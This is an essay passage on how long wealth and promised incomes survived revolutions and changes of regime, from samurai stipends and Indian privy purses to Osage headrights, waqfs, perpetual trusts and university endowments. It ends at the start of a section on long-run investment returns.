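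### The grandchildren of China's old elite

*Persistence through Revolutions* (Alesina, Seror and colleagues, 2020) combines archival records from the time of the Chinese revolution with modern household surveys and census data. It uses the surveys to compare people whose grandparents belonged to the old elite, such as landlords and rich peasants, with people whose grandparents did not.

A study of China found that the revolutions reduced inequality in the short run. Land reform levelled wealth, and the Cultural Revolution closed universities and kept landlords' children out of many schools and jobs. In that generation, the differences in income and values between the old elite and everyone else largely disappeared. But the elite's grandchildren now earn 17% more than other people. A later version of the study puts the gap at 16% and finds that they also have about 11% more years of schooling.

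The grandchildren are also more individualistic than other people, more in favour of markets and education, and more likely to believe that hard work brings success. Alesina and colleagues argue that parents passed on these values at home, where the state could not easily stop them. In the later version, they also stress skills and ties between relatives. The study can't measure exactly how much each contributed, because families that valued education usually had more of it too.

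A gap of 17% is small compared with what these families lost. If wealth of ten times the average had faded at the rate that Clark and Cummins found for rich English surnames, the grandchildren would still have had about 3.5 times the average. The comparison is loose, since earnings are distributed more equally than land. The survey also excludes landlords' families who were killed or fled abroad, and the survivors may have been unusually capable or lucky. The grandchildren also benefited when China restored university entrance exams in 1977 and, in 1979, removed the class labels that had held their parents back.

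### What owners could save

Land was the easiest property to take because its owner could not move or hide it. A French noble who emigrated might save his life and his jewels, but he gave the government a legal reason to sell his estate.

Property abroad was much safer, but owners had to move it early. Shanghai mill owners shipped money and machinery to Hong Kong in the late 1940s and built a large textile industry there. Felix Yusupov, heir to one of the largest fortunes in Russia, escaped with jewels and two Rembrandts but lost his family's estates and palaces. Foreign investments protected people only from their own government, so Parisians with money in Russia lost nearly everything.

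Skills and contacts were harder to confiscate than property. Rong Yiren, whose family had owned flour and textile mills in Shanghai, stayed in China and lost the firms to the state. In 1979 the government asked him to set up a state investment company, and in 1993 he became China's vice-president. Hardly anyone else recovered as much, and he did so by working for the state.

### Did idle owners fare worse?

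Chinese land law came closest to punishing idleness. Officials classed a family as landlords if it did little or no farm work and lived mainly on rent. The 1950 law took the land that landlords let to tenants, but generally allowed a rich peasant who worked alongside hired labourers to keep the fields he farmed, even if they covered the same area.

The Russian constitution of 1918 denied the vote to people who lived on interest, rent or profits, but also to private traders and anyone who hired workers for profit, however hard they worked. In France, the Assembly dissolved contemplative monasteries in 1790 and spared orders that taught or nursed until 1792. But idle nobles usually kept their land if they stayed in France, and even a hard-working merchant could lose his by fleeing.

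Owners who were useful to the new government got better terms, but these were mainly salaries rather than protection for their property. The Bolsheviks hired former factory managers and tsarist officers because they had too few of their own, and Chinese officials wanted business owners to keep running their firms. In China, working managers and passive shareholders received the same 5% interest, and the payments stopped for both in 1966.

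In Russia and China, farmers who worked their own land mostly lost it too, but later than the landlords did. From 1930 the Soviet government deported about 1.8 million people from families it classed as rich peasants, many of them successful farmers who did their own work. By the end of 1956, collective farms in China had absorbed nearly all the farmland, including the plots taken from landlords and given to poor peasants only a few years before.

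## Owners who kept an income after losing political power

Some ruling groups kept their income for a time after losing power. Governments in Japan, China and India promised money to people they had just displaced, usually because paying them was cheaper than fighting them. Oil royalties in Oklahoma and princely estates in Germany also help show how long an income lasts once its owners can no longer defend it.

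### Japan's samurai

The samurai were Japan's hereditary warriors and officials, and made up about 5% of the population. Each family received a stipend, usually in rice, from the shogun (the military ruler) or a regional lord. A new imperial government came to power in 1868, and in 1871 it took over the lords' domains and the stipends they owed. It no longer needed a warrior class after it began conscripting commoners in 1873, but stipends still cost it about a third of its revenue.

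The shogun's retainers, who were on the losing side, lost stipends first. Nakamura, in *National Unification and Land Reform in the Modernization Process of Japan (2)*, estimates that they had lost 82% of their stipends by January 1870. The domains also cut stipends, mostly for the higher ranks, and by 1871 the country's total stipends had fallen by 38%. At the end of 1873 the government introduced a tax of up to 35% on stipends and offered to buy out small hereditary ones for six years' payments. About 95,000 people eventually took a buyout, and many spent the money immediately on living costs.

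In September 1875 the government began paying stipends in cash instead of rice, partly to protect itself from rising rice prices. The stipends were now fixed in money, so they bought less when prices rose. In August 1876 it ordered everyone who still had a stipend to accept government bonds instead.

Holders of the smallest ordinary stipends received bonds worth 14 years' payments at 7% interest, which gave them 98% of their old income each year. Holders of the largest received bonds worth only five years' payments at 5%, which gave them 25%. Basco and Tang's *The Samurai Bond* therefore puts the greatest loss at 75% of the stipend. Nakamura gives 65% because he compares the interest with the stipend after tax.

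The poorer samurai kept nearly all of an income that was already too small to live on. About 84% of recipients got 7% bonds, worth 415 yen on average. These paid 29 yen a year, or 8 sen a day, when a labourer earned 24 sen a day. Only 519 people, mostly former lords, received enough interest to live like the upper class. When the lords gave up their domains in 1869, the government set their personal income at a tenth of the domains' revenue, which was more than many of them had received before.

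Nakamura calculates that by 1879 the interest on these bonds and the earlier buyouts came to 42% of the stipends' 1869 value, or 35% at 1878 prices.

Samurai revolts broke out in 1876 and 1877, and the government printed money to pay for suppressing the largest one. The price of rice doubled between 1877 and 1881, from 5.16 to 10.49 yen (Shindo 1954, *The Inflation in the Early Meiji Era*). If that price was for a koku, a measure of about five bushels, 29 yen of interest bought 5.6 koku in 1877 and 2.8 in 1881.

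The price of rice had fallen back to 5.37 yen by 1884, so a family that kept its bond regained most of the lost purchasing power. But few families could wait that long. In the regions Nakamura has figures for, which cover 31% of the bonds, former samurai held only 17.8% of the original amount by 1882–83. The government finished redeeming the bonds in 1906, but by then most of the money was probably going to people who had bought them.

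Former samurai also led the government that ended the stipends. They had official salaries and no longer shared the interests of the hundreds of thousands who lived on stipends alone.

### India's princes

More than 500 princes had governed parts of India under British supervision. After independence in 1947 they gave up their states, and in return many received a privy purse, a tax-free yearly payment. The Nawab of Rampur, for example, was entitled to 700,000 rupees a year, according to the Supreme Court of India (2019). The constitution of 1950 charged the purses directly to national revenue, so parliament did not have to approve them every year. But it barred the courts from hearing disputes over the agreements the princes had signed.

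By 1970 about 280 princes shared roughly 48 million rupees a year in privy purses, around a thousandth of central government spending. Prices had about doubled since 1950, so a fixed purse bought about half as much. Abolishing the purses would therefore save little, and the government argued for it on grounds of equality. The Government of India's *The Constitution (Twenty-Sixth Amendment) Act, 1971* (1971) describes the purses as "unrelated to any current functions and social purposes".

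An amendment needed a two-thirds majority in both houses of parliament. The first attempt failed in the upper house by one vote in September 1970. The next day the president issued orders that withdrew recognition from every prince and stopped the purses at once. Casemine, a legal database, reproduces the order sent to the ruler of Gwalior. The princes sued, arguing that the purse was their property, and the Supreme Court ruled in their favour in December.

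Prime Minister Indira Gandhi then called an early election, campaigned partly on abolishing the purses, and won by a landslide. Parliament passed the amendment in December 1971, during a war with Pakistan, and it became law on the 28th, according to the legal database Indian Kanoon.

The princes received no compensation. In the upper house's debate, published as Rajya Sabha's *The Constitution (Twenty-Sixth Amendment) Bill, 1971* (1971), government supporter A. P. Jain estimated that only 25 or 30 princes were very rich. He wanted the government to help the poorer ones, and thought all the princes would have got a better deal if they had agreed to abolition earlier.

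Some princes challenged the amendment in the Supreme Court of India and lost (*Raghunathrao Ganpatrao Etc. Etc. v. Union of India*, 1993). One judge accepted that abolition might break a fair bargain in which the princes had given up their sovereignty, but held that parliament could still do it. The constitution had protected the princes from the president and from a simple majority in parliament, but they had no legal defence once the government controlled two-thirds of both houses.

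Even this group had some political influence. Princes could vote and stand for election, several sat in parliament, and their allies had blocked the first proposed amendment. They also kept palaces and other private property, which some turned into hotels.

Britain annexed the kingdom of Awadh in 1856, but descendants of its royal family in Lucknow still draw pensions that come from loans their ancestors made to the East India Company. These pensions are older and much smaller than the privy purses, and have lasted longer. The amounts are fixed in rupees and families have divided them for generations, so some people receive only a few rupees a month.

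### The Qing court

China's last dynasty, the Qing, gave up power in February 1912. The new republic promised the six-year-old emperor, Puyi, four million taels of silver a year. He could also keep his title and, for the time being, live in the palace in Beijing.

Nobody could make the republic keep its promise to pay. Payment depended on Yuan Shikai, the general who had negotiated the promise, until he died in 1916, and then on a series of military governments that were short of money. They paid late and often only in part, and the court pawned and sold treasures to cover its costs. In 1917 a loyalist general restored Puyi to the throne for twelve days, which gave republicans a reason to see the court as a threat.

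In November 1924 the warlord Feng Yuxiang sent troops to expel Puyi from the palace. The government abolished his title and promised him half a million silver dollars a year instead. He seems to have received little or none of it.

### The Osage and other Native Americans

The Osage people of Oklahoma jointly owned the oil under their reservation. In 1906 Congress gave each of 2,229 tribal members a headright, an equal share of the mineral income, while the federal government held the minerals in trust. By the mid-1920s a headright paid about $13,000 a year, roughly nine times what the average American worker earned.

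County courts appointed guardians, mostly local white businessmen and lawyers, for many Osages whom officials considered incompetent, which in practice often meant anyone with enough Osage ancestry. Under a 1921 law, an adult with a guardian could usually receive only $4,000 a year of their own money. Guardians overcharged for goods, took kickbacks from shops or stole money. A government study estimated that they had taken at least $8 million by 1925.

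Some people killed Osages for their headrights. William Hale, a local cattleman, arranged the murders of several relatives of his nephew's Osage wife so that she would inherit their headrights. Investigators counted at least two dozen suspicious deaths in the early 1920s, and the true number was probably higher. In 1925 Congress barred most outsiders from inheriting headrights.

Osage headrights still pay, though non-Osage people and institutions own about a quarter of them. In 2011 the federal government paid $380 million to settle claims that it had mismanaged the tribe's trust. The oil companies paid royalties throughout, and the people who controlled the owners' money or stood to inherit it caused the worst losses.

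Native Americans elsewhere lost the property itself. From 1887 Congress divided many reservations into family plots and opened much of the remaining land to settlers. Families could not sell their plots at first. Once officials lifted this restriction, many sold cheaply or lost their land over unpaid taxes. Native American landholdings fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934, a loss of 2.2% a year, with a half-life of about 31 years.

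The federal government also collected rent and royalties on land it still held in trust for individuals. Elouise Cobell, a Blackfeet banker, sued in 1996 because the government could not show how much it had collected or whom it had paid. The government settled for $3.4 billion in 2009, including $1.9 billion mainly to buy up plots that generations of heirs had divided into tiny shares.

### Owners with allies or votes

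British slave-owners did much better when Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833. Dozens of them sat in Parliament or had relatives there. The government paid owners £20 million, about 40% of its yearly spending and a little under half the assessed value of the people they had enslaved. It also let owners demand unpaid labour from most of those people until 1838. The roughly 800,000 people it freed got no money.

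Germany's princes lost their thrones in the revolution of 1918 but kept a strong legal position. The constitution of 1919 protected property, and many judges had served under the monarchy. In June 1926 Communists and Social Democrats forced a referendum on taking the princes' property without compensation. About 14.5 million people voted in favour and fewer than 600,000 against, but the proposal failed because it needed the support of about 20 million people, half of all eligible voters. Opponents had urged people to stay at home.

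Prussia reached a settlement that left its former royal family, the Hohenzollerns, with large estates and 15 million marks. The Soviet authorities seized the eastern estates in 1945. Bavaria had settled with its own royal family in 1923 by creating a fund that owns land, buildings and art. The fund still pays the family about €14 million a year.

Unlike the other groups, Alaskans who receive oil dividends all belong to the population that elects the government. The state invests part of its oil revenue in the Alaska Permanent Fund and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. State law contains a formula for the amount, but Governor Bill Walker did not follow it in 2016. The state's supreme court then ruled that the payments were not mandatory, according to the Juneau Independent.

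| Year | Dividend under the formula | Actual payment |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $2,350 | $1,100 |
| 2025 | about $3,800 | $1,000 |
| 2026 | about $3,800 | $1,200 |

The formula figures come from Alaska Public Media's *PFD announcement fanfare is gone as dividends are cut in half* (2017), Fortune (2025) and the Miami Herald. After inflation, the 2025 dividend was the smallest in the state's history, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). The latest dividend includes a $200 energy relief payment. The state began paying the dividend on 1 October 2026, according to the schedule in the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026).

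Alaskans also want public services, and the state has no personal income tax. The Juneau Empire reports that the fund pays for 50 to 60% of state operations. A dividend at the full formula would cost about as much as the state's education and health departments combined. A smaller dividend leaves voters with more services, so they are choosing between two uses of their own money. They still have some influence over the size of the dividend, because legislators have approved larger ones in election years since 2020.

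### How long the promises lasted

The table covers the claims whose duration is reasonably clear.

| Claim | What backed it | Years paid | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samurai stipends | Government decision | 8 (1868–1876) | Compulsory exchange for bonds |
| Qing court's allowance | Agreement with the republic | 12 (1912–1924) | Troops expelled the court |
| Hohenzollern estates in eastern Germany | Settlement with Prussia | 19 (1926–1945) | Soviet confiscation |
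| Indian privy purses | Constitution | 22 (1950–1971) | Abolition without compensation |
| Alaska's dividend at the legal formula | Ordinary state law | About 33 (1983–2015) | Smaller payments since 2016 |
| Bavarian royal family's income | Fund with its own assets | 103 so far (from 1923) | Still paid |
| Osage headrights | Minerals in federal trust | 120 so far (from 1906) | Still paid, after widespread theft |
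| Awadh pensions | Old loans to the East India Company | 170 so far (from 1856) | Still paid, but nearly worthless |

The three promises that governments made to displaced rulers and warriors in Asia lasted 8, 12 and 22 years. With three endings in 42 years of payment, the estimated chance of a promise ending is about 7% a year, which gives a half-life of about ten years. But historians know these cases well because they ended dramatically. Adding the Bavarian, Osage and Awadh claims raises the total to 435 years of payment with no more endings, which lowers the estimate to 0.7% a year and lengthens the half-life to a century.

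Neither figure is a reliable estimate, because the first sample contains only failures and the second adds claims known to have survived. A reliable estimate would have to start from a list of every such promise governments made, including minor pensions that nobody wrote about.

The comparison suggests that a claim to income lasts longer when its own assets back it. The Bavarian fund and the Osage mineral trust produce income without a yearly payment from the state budget, whereas the samurai, the Qing court and the Indian princes depended on public revenue. Eight cases are too few to establish this, and the eastern Hohenzollern estates are a clear exception.

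### Did other owners lose property too?

The Indian government kept paying its loans and pensions, although opponents of the amendment had argued that a government willing to break its promise to the princes would repudiate those next. Business owners had more to fear, because the same government nationalised 14 large banks in 1969 and most coal mines between 1971 and 1973. In December 1971, Parliament passed another amendment that weakened the right to compensation for property. One political programme explains these losses better than a chain reaction that began with the princes, because the bank takeovers came before the princes lost their purses, and the abolition of the zamindars came nearly twenty years earlier.

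Japan's government treated some owners much better than others in the same few years. When it took over the domains' debts, it repaid foreign lenders 3.45 million of 4 million yen in cash. It quietly let domains repay farmers who had paid taxes in advance, because it feared a revolt. Domestic lenders as a whole lost about 80% of their money, by Nakamura's estimate, and many big Osaka moneylenders went bankrupt. Meanwhile, the government gave farmers legal title to their land.

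Japan's cuts to samurai stipends do not seem to have frightened foreign investors. The government had already cut the stipends of the shogun's retainers by more than four-fifths, yet the interest rate on its London loans fell from 9% on the first, in 1870, to 7% on the second, in 1873. It used the second loan to help buy out other samurai.

The United States also kept most other property secure while Native Americans lost nearly two-thirds of their land. Many settlers gained farms as a result, so they had little reason to see it as a threat to their own titles. In revolutionary Russia, by contrast, landlords, bankers and industrialists all lost their property within months.

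In most of these countries, governments protected the groups whose money, votes or cooperation they needed. The evidence covers what governments took, but not how much other owners worried or whether they invested less.

Legal protection for one group of owners did not reliably extend to others. President Paul von Hindenburg opposed the 1926 referendum on expropriating Germany's former princes as an attack on the rule of law. From 1933 the Nazi government, which he appointed, drove Jewish owners out of their businesses and homes, while most former princes kept their estates.

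## Endowments, waqfs and trusts meant to last for ever

The Bavarian royal family still draws an income partly because the money comes from a fund that owns land and buildings. Founders of monasteries, colleges and charities had used the same arrangement for centuries. The founder gives land or money, fixes what the income is for, and appoints trustees who manage the assets without owning them. In the strictest form, the trustees can never sell the assets.

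A perpetual endowment never passes to an heir, so no heir can squander it and no death duties are due. But the trustees act for a founder who is dead and can't dismiss them if they start running the fund for their own benefit. The fund may also grow large while few people have a reason to defend it.

An endowment's purpose can also become obsolete. Thomas Betton, an English merchant who died in the 1720s, left half the income from his fortune to ransom British captives from North African pirates. A century later hardly any captives remained, and about £100,000 had piled up unspent. The courts eventually gave the money to schools under the *cy-près* doctrine, which lets them redirect a charity's funds to a similar purpose.

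### Waqfs as a shelter from rulers

A waqf is an endowment under Islamic law. The founder declared land or a building inalienable for ever and named a purpose, such as supporting a mosque or a soup kitchen. A manager called a *mutawalli* ran it under the supervision of a local judge. By the end of the eighteenth century the Ottoman Empire had roughly 20,000 waqfs, whose combined income equalled about a third of the state's revenue.

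Kuran (2001) argues in *The Provision of Public Goods under Islamic Law* that many waqf founders wanted to protect their wealth from the sultan. Rulers often confiscated private property, especially from officials who had fallen out of favour, but seizing a waqf made a ruler look impious. A founder could appoint himself as the first manager, take a salary, and choose relatives to succeed him. He could also avoid Islamic inheritance law, which reserves two-thirds of an estate for relatives in fixed shares.

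In return, founders had to pay for something the public wanted. Among Turkish waqfs registered in the eighteenth century, 75% mainly served the founder's family but also spent significant sums on outsiders, 18% were purely charitable, and only 7% gave outsiders nothing. Members of the ruling class founded 80 to 90% of these waqfs, so most founders had power and expected to lose it.

Waqf status gave property real but incomplete protection from rulers. In the two and a half centuries before the Ottomans conquered Egypt in 1517, six of its rulers tried to confiscate major waqfs, and judges largely stopped them. In the 1470s the Ottoman sultan Mehmed II turned hundreds of waqf villages into state property, but his son gave them back. The Ottomans later tried to tax Egypt's waqfs instead of confiscating them. *Shariʿa and Governance in Ottoman Egypt* (Atçıl and Markiewicz 2024) describes a dispute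 among scholars over this plan, which the leading jurist Ebussuud Efendi supported.

Kuran's explanation also fits differences between places. Officials in seventeenth-century Bursa, in north-west Turkey, seldom lost their property and founded few family waqfs. In nineteenth-century Egypt, where high officials were in much more danger, they founded many more. This shows that owners believed waqfs were safer, though it doesn't show how much safer they were.

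### The price of fixed rules

The manager of a waqf had to follow the founder's instructions even when they no longer made sense. If trade routes moved away from an inn the waqf supported, he could not spend the money on a port instead. The usual deed allowed only one set of changes, after which the rules were permanent. In 1789 the manager of a large Jerusalem waqf refused to hire a money changer because the founder, 237 years earlier, had not provided for one.

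Other historians think waqfs were more flexible in practice. Miriam Hoexter found that managers of a waqf in Algiers enlarged it over two centuries by buying, selling and exchanging property. Ronald Jennings found that courts in Trabzon allowed repairs, new rents and long leases. Haim Gerber describes a jurist who was willing to let the income of a seventeenth-century mosque go to another mosque because the first had lost its congregation.

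Kuran replies that these changes were often slow, expensive and legally doubtful. A manager who relied on an ambiguous deed could face a lawsuit from anyone who lost out from the change. Routine evasion also weakened respect for the system, which made it easier for governments to take over waqfs in the nineteenth century.

Rigidity probably wasted a lot of money, but it explains the takeovers less well. English monasteries were corporations that could sell land and change how they used it, yet they lost everything three centuries before the waqfs were taken over. Kuran (2013), in *Institutional Roots of Authoritarian Rule in the Middle East*, offers what may be a better explanation. Each waqf existed only to provide its own service, so waqfs could not form lasting political coalitions. Together they had enormous wealth, but thousands of separate managers could not easily defend it.

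### How long cash waqfs lasted

Some Ottoman founders set up cash waqfs, which were endowed with money instead of land. The manager lent the money out and spent the interest on the waqf's purpose. Jurists argued for over a century about whether such a waqf could be perpetual. In *Ottoman Cash Waqfs Revisited*, Cizakca (2010) used registers from Bursa between 1555 and 1823 to examine how long cash waqfs lasted. Of the 761 he identified, 148 (19%) lasted more than a century.

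If the yearly risk was constant, a 19% survival rate means that about 1.6% of cash waqfs disappeared each year, a half-life of 42 years. The true survival rate could be lower, because Cizakca used registers about 20 years apart and counted waqfs that appeared in several of them, so he probably missed many that failed quickly. It could also be higher, because he lost track of some long-lived waqfs when clerks left out the district's name, and those that began after 1723 could not complete a century before his records end.

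The waqfs that lasted usually added to their capital. One Bursa waqf, which helped residents of the Orhan Gazi district pay their taxes, lent 2,729 *grus* (silver coins) to 20 people in 1785. It earned 257.5 grus in interest, spent 86.5 and reinvested the other 171. In a sample of 36 waqfs that lasted a century, 29 had increased their original capital through reinvestment or gifts. But Cizakca does not give the same figure for waqfs that failed, and a waqf that lasts longer has more time to receive gifts.

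Managers may also have enriched themselves by relending their waqfs' money. Nearly all these waqfs charged 9 to 12%, while borrowers in Istanbul paid 18 to 25% in the late seventeenth century. A manager who borrowed 1,000 grus from his own waqf at 11% and lent it in Istanbul at 20% would have made 90 grus a year. Cizakca thinks many did this, because managers borrowed more and more from their own waqfs. But his records of borrowers begin only in 1749, and the Istanbul rate he found for 1748 was 10%, which left no profit in relending.

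### Governments take over the waqfs

In 1826 Sultan Mahmud II destroyed the Janissaries, the soldiers who had often limited a sultan's power. He then put nearly all the empire's waqfs under a new ministry, which collected their income. According to Cizakca, the ministry at first returned enough of it to cover the waqfs' needs. Later governments called these payments "aid" and cut them to a quarter of the original amount. In 1954 the Turkish republic pooled the capital of the remaining cash waqfs to create a bank.

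In September 1952, within days of its land reform, Egypt's new military government abolished family waqfs and made the beneficiaries outright owners of the property. Families could now sell the property, but it was no longer protected from division, and large holdings became subject to the reform's limit on land ownership. The following year the government took control of charitable waqfs and could redirect their income to other purposes.

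India still has a very large number of waqfs, and their legal position is uncertain. Parliament passed the Waqf (Amendment) Act in April 2025. It requires founders to have practised Islam for at least five years, puts non-Muslims on the boards that supervise waqfs, and lets government officials investigate whether waqf land belongs to the state. It also stops property from becoming a waqf through long religious use without a deed. The government argues that the law makes management more transparent, while opponents see it as interference in Muslim institutions.

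In September 2025 the Supreme Court suspended the five-year requirement until states make rules for applying it. It also suspended officials' power to decide the status of disputed property and limited non-Muslims to four seats on the central council and three of the eleven on each state board, but left most of the Act in force. Officials cannot evict a waqf or change the land records until a tribunal has decided who owns the land, according to Patrika's *वक्फ संशोधन कानून पर सुप्रीम कोर्ट का फैसला*.

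On 3 November 2026, India's Supreme Court scheduled the main hearing on the validity of the Waqf Amendment Act for 21 January 2027 (Business Standard, *SC defers pleas challenging Waqf Amendment Act validity to January 2027*, 2026). The court also allowed people whose petitions it had set aside to file new ones (Bakshi, *Waqf Amendment Act 2025*, 2026).

Many waqfs lack secure government records. In *UMEED portal and the crisis of trust*, an opinion column critical of the Act, Shrivastava puts the number of waqf properties at 872,000 and says that only 27% were on the new government register. Age can make a claim harder to prove, because a centuries-old mosque may have no deed to upload.

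### Mortmain and the monasteries

Medieval English lords lost money when land passed to the Church. They collected a payment when a tenant died and took the profits of the estate while his heir was a child, but a monastery never died or had a child heir. Lawyers called this kind of ownership *mortmain*, or "dead hand". A statute of 1279 banned such transfers, but kings sold licences that allowed them. The law slowed the growth of church land but did not affect land the Church already held.

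By the 1530s monasteries owned perhaps a fifth of England. Henry VIII needed money and had broken with the pope, whom many monks and nuns still obeyed. An act of 1536 dissolved the monasteries with incomes below £200 a year, and by 1540 the king had closed the rest, bringing the total to over 800. Nearly thirty abbots sat in the House of Lords, but they could not prevent the closures.

Monks who cooperated got pensions, typically around £5 or £6 a year. These were fixed in money terms, and prices rose by more than half over the next twenty years. In 1547 Edward VI's government also closed the chantries, endowments that paid priests to say masses for the founder's soul. It considered this purpose superstitious.

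The Crown quickly sold much of the monastic land, which created a powerful group of owners who wanted to keep it. In 1554, Parliament agreed to let the Catholic Mary I restore the pope's authority only after his representative had promised that the buyers could keep their land.

Spain and Mexico sold church property three centuries later, as France had done after 1789. Spain began selling the monasteries' land in 1836, during a civil war, and accepted government bonds as payment at face value, although they traded for far less. A law of 1855 extended the sales to more church property and to land owned by towns. Over the century Spain sold about 10 million hectares, a fifth of the country. In 1851 the state agreed to support the clergy, who received public salaries in place of rents.

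Mexico's liberal government passed a law in 1856 that forced the Church to sell its land and houses to the tenants for about 17 years' rent, a price at which the rent was a 6% return. Church leaders supported the conservatives in the civil war that followed. In 1859 the liberals took the remaining property without payment.

### The case against perpetual foundations

The French economist Turgot made the best-known case against perpetual foundations in the *Encyclopédie* in 1757. He thought that founders could not foresee what later generations would need, and that their enthusiasm would not pass to the officials who later ran the foundations. He also argued that free food and lodging could attract people who would otherwise work. He concluded that the government could change or abolish old foundations, just as the living would eventually have to dig up tombs to grow food if every person who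 had ever lived had kept one.

Arthur Hobhouse had supervised English charities as an official before he published *The Dead Hand* in 1880. He argued that the public should not have to accept a gift on whatever terms the donor chose, and that a living authority should always be able to change how an endowment uses its property. He would have allowed endowments but ended the founder's permanent control over them.

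John Stuart Mill agreed that founders should not control property for ever, but he valued endowments because they could support unpopular ideas that neither the government nor paying customers would fund. If officials can redirect a fund whenever they think of a better use, it does little to protect ideas they dislike. Mill wanted the state to follow the founder's wishes for a period and then revise them. That seems a sensible compromise, but it works only if the government changes the fund's purpose without keeping the money.

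### Private trusts and the Thellusson will

English courts allowed charitable trusts to last for ever but developed the rule against perpetuities to limit private family trusts. Under the rule, any future right to the trust property had to be certain from the start to either take effect or fail within 21 years of the death of someone already alive. In practice a family could tie up property for about a century.

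Peter Thellusson, a London merchant, used nearly all the time the rule allowed. When he died in 1797, he left land and over £600,000 to accumulate until every son, grandson and great-grandson then alive had died. The money would then go to the senior male heirs. Contemporaries feared that the fortune could grow large enough to threaten the state. In 1800 Parliament limited such accumulation, usually to 21 years, but the House of Lords upheld Thellusson's will in 1805.

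The last of these descendants died in 1856. At 4% a year, £600,000 would have grown tenfold by then, but by most accounts the fortune was barely larger than at the start. Decades of lawsuits and poor management had used up much of the income. The trustees also had to buy land, which brought in less than other investments and cost money to maintain.

Benjamin Franklin's experiment was smaller and more successful. When he died in 1790, he left Boston and Philadelphia £1,000 each to lend to young married craftsmen at 5% interest. He expected each fund to reach £131,000 after a hundred years. Each city would then spend £100,000 and let the rest grow for another century, to about £4 million, or nearly $20 million at the old gold exchange rate.

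Franklin's Boston fund ended with about $5 million and his Philadelphia fund with just over $2 million. Neither government confiscated the money. The funds fell short because some borrowers never repaid, returns were low, and the loans became less useful as factories replaced the small workshops Franklin had known. Early in the nineteenth century, Boston's managers put most of the money into a life insurance company, which ignored Franklin's purpose but earned a steadier return.

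Many American states now let families create trusts that last for centuries or for ever. South Dakota abolished the rule against perpetuities in 1983, Delaware did so for most property in 1995, and others followed to attract trust business. The law professors Robert Sitkoff and Max Schanzenbach estimated in 2005 that about $100 billion had moved to states that had abolished the rule.

The tax saving can be large. Since January 2026, an American can put $15 million into such a trust without paying federal tax on transfers to later generations. If the trust earns 3% a year after inflation and pays nothing out, it grows to about $215 million in 90 years. If each generation owned the money directly and paid a 40% tax every 30 years, about $46 million would be left.

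Each heir's share of a perpetual trust still shrinks as the family grows. The oldest of these trusts are only about forty years old, so they provide no evidence yet on whether a private family fund can last for centuries.

### Why Oxford and Cambridge colleges survived

Colleges at Oxford and Cambridge have drawn part of their income from rents since the thirteenth century, and they kept their land when the monasteries lost theirs. Kuran cites a legal historian who thinks that the 1264 statutes of Merton College, Oxford, would have passed as a waqf deed if they had been written in Arabic.

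The colleges of Oxford and Cambridge nearly lost their property in the 1540s. An act of 1545 let Henry VIII take over colleges as well as chantries. Cambridge scholars had friends at court, including the queen, Catherine Parr, and the heir's tutor, John Cheke. The king let sympathetic academics survey the university's finances, and they reported that most colleges spent more than they earned. In 1546 he founded Trinity College, Cambridge, and refounded Christ Church, Oxford. The 1547 act that closed the chantries spared the colleges of both universities.

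Being useful helped the colleges survive, since they trained clergy and officials whom the government needed. But usefulness was not enough to save an institution that belonged to a group the king wanted to destroy. Oxford's colleges for monks closed along with the monasteries that owned them. Many monastic hospitals closed too, although people still needed them.

Former students in power seem to have made more difference, at least in England. From 1604 to 1950, Oxford and Cambridge each elected two members of parliament. But revolutionary France closed its universities in 1793, although many of its leaders had studied at them.

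Flexible rules explain less of the colleges' early survival. Until the nineteenth century most fellows could not marry, and only Anglicans could hold fellowships. Parliament began rewriting the statutes in the 1850s, when critics were attacking the universities as idle and outdated. A 1576 law probably did more to protect the colleges' income. It made them take a third of their rent on new leases in grain or its current value, which shielded them from inflation.

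England has also had no successful foreign invasion or revolution since 1688, so these colleges have faced fewer dangers than most. Clark Kerr, a former president of the University of California, counted about 85 Western institutions that had survived since 1520 and found that 70 were universities. His count leaves out the universities that closed, including more than a dozen in Germany around the time of the Napoleonic wars. Many of the survivors lost their land and now depend on public money.

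### The American endowment tax

The United States began taxing the investment income of its richest private universities in 2017, at 1.4%. In July 2025 Congress raised the rate to 4% for some and to 8% for those with endowments of more than $2 million per student. President Trump, who signed the law, and Vice-President Vance both have Ivy League degrees, so having alumni in power did not protect these universities from the increase.

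Harvard expects to pay about $300 million a year in tax on its endowment. Farrington (2026), in *Harvard's $68 Billion Endowment Faces A $300 Million Tax*, calculates that this is 14 times what its undergraduates receive in federal aid. The tax is about 0.44% of the endowment, and losing that share every year for 50 years would leave the fund about 20% smaller than it would otherwise have been.

So far, rising markets have hidden any effect on the size of endowments. In the year to June 2026, endowments grew by 27% at Harvard, 26% at Yale and 37% at Washington University in St. Louis, according to Higher Ed Dive's *A look at the eye-popping endowment gains at Harvard, WashU, Stanford*. Washington University's gain came partly from a $50 million investment in SpaceX that had grown to a tenth of its portfolio. None of these universities had yet paid the higher tax rate for a full year.

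The tax bill also rises in good years. Yale expects to owe about $900 million on its latest gains, compared with $350 million in an ordinary year, according to newmoney's *Ivy League*. Yale says this leaves less for student aid, research and teaching. Supporters hope for the opposite, and The College Fix's *Trump endowment tax pays off for poorer students* (2026) reports on a New York Times article arguing that the tax encourages universities to spend money on students instead of saving it. Several rich universities have made their aid more generous, but the tax may not be the reason, because they were also under pressure over fees of nearly $100,000 a year.

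Universities could lose much more if the government withdrew their tax exemption. In September 2026 the Treasury published draft rules that would let the tax authority withdraw it from schools and universities whose admissions or scholarships it considers racially discriminatory, according to The Insider's *Администрация Трампа выпустила проект правил, позволяющий лишать школы налоговых льгот*. A university could challenge the decision in court, but if it lost, it could owe the ordinary 21% corporate tax on its investment income.

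## What passive investors earned over the long run

Economists have tried to measure what the average passive investor earned by collecting more than a century of prices, dividends and rents, including some from countries where war or revolution closed the stock exchange. Histories of ruined landlords and long-lived colleges can't show this average, because people tend to write about dramatic losses and unusual survivals.

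*The Rate of Return on Everything, 1870-2015* (Òscar Jordà and colleagues, 2019) covers the widest range of assets. It estimates returns on shares, housing, government bonds and short-term government bills in 16 advanced economies. *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026* (Dimson, Marsh and Staunton, 2026) covers shares, bonds and bills from 1900 to the end of 2025.

Two other teams looked more closely at countries where shareholders did badly. Jorion and Goetzmann (1999), in *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century*, collected share prices from 39 markets. Anarkulova, Cederburg and O'Doherty (2021), in *Stocks for the Long Run?*, estimated the chance of losing money after inflation by holding shares in a developed country for 30 years.

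| Data | Coverage | Results after inflation | Russia, China and other interrupted markets |
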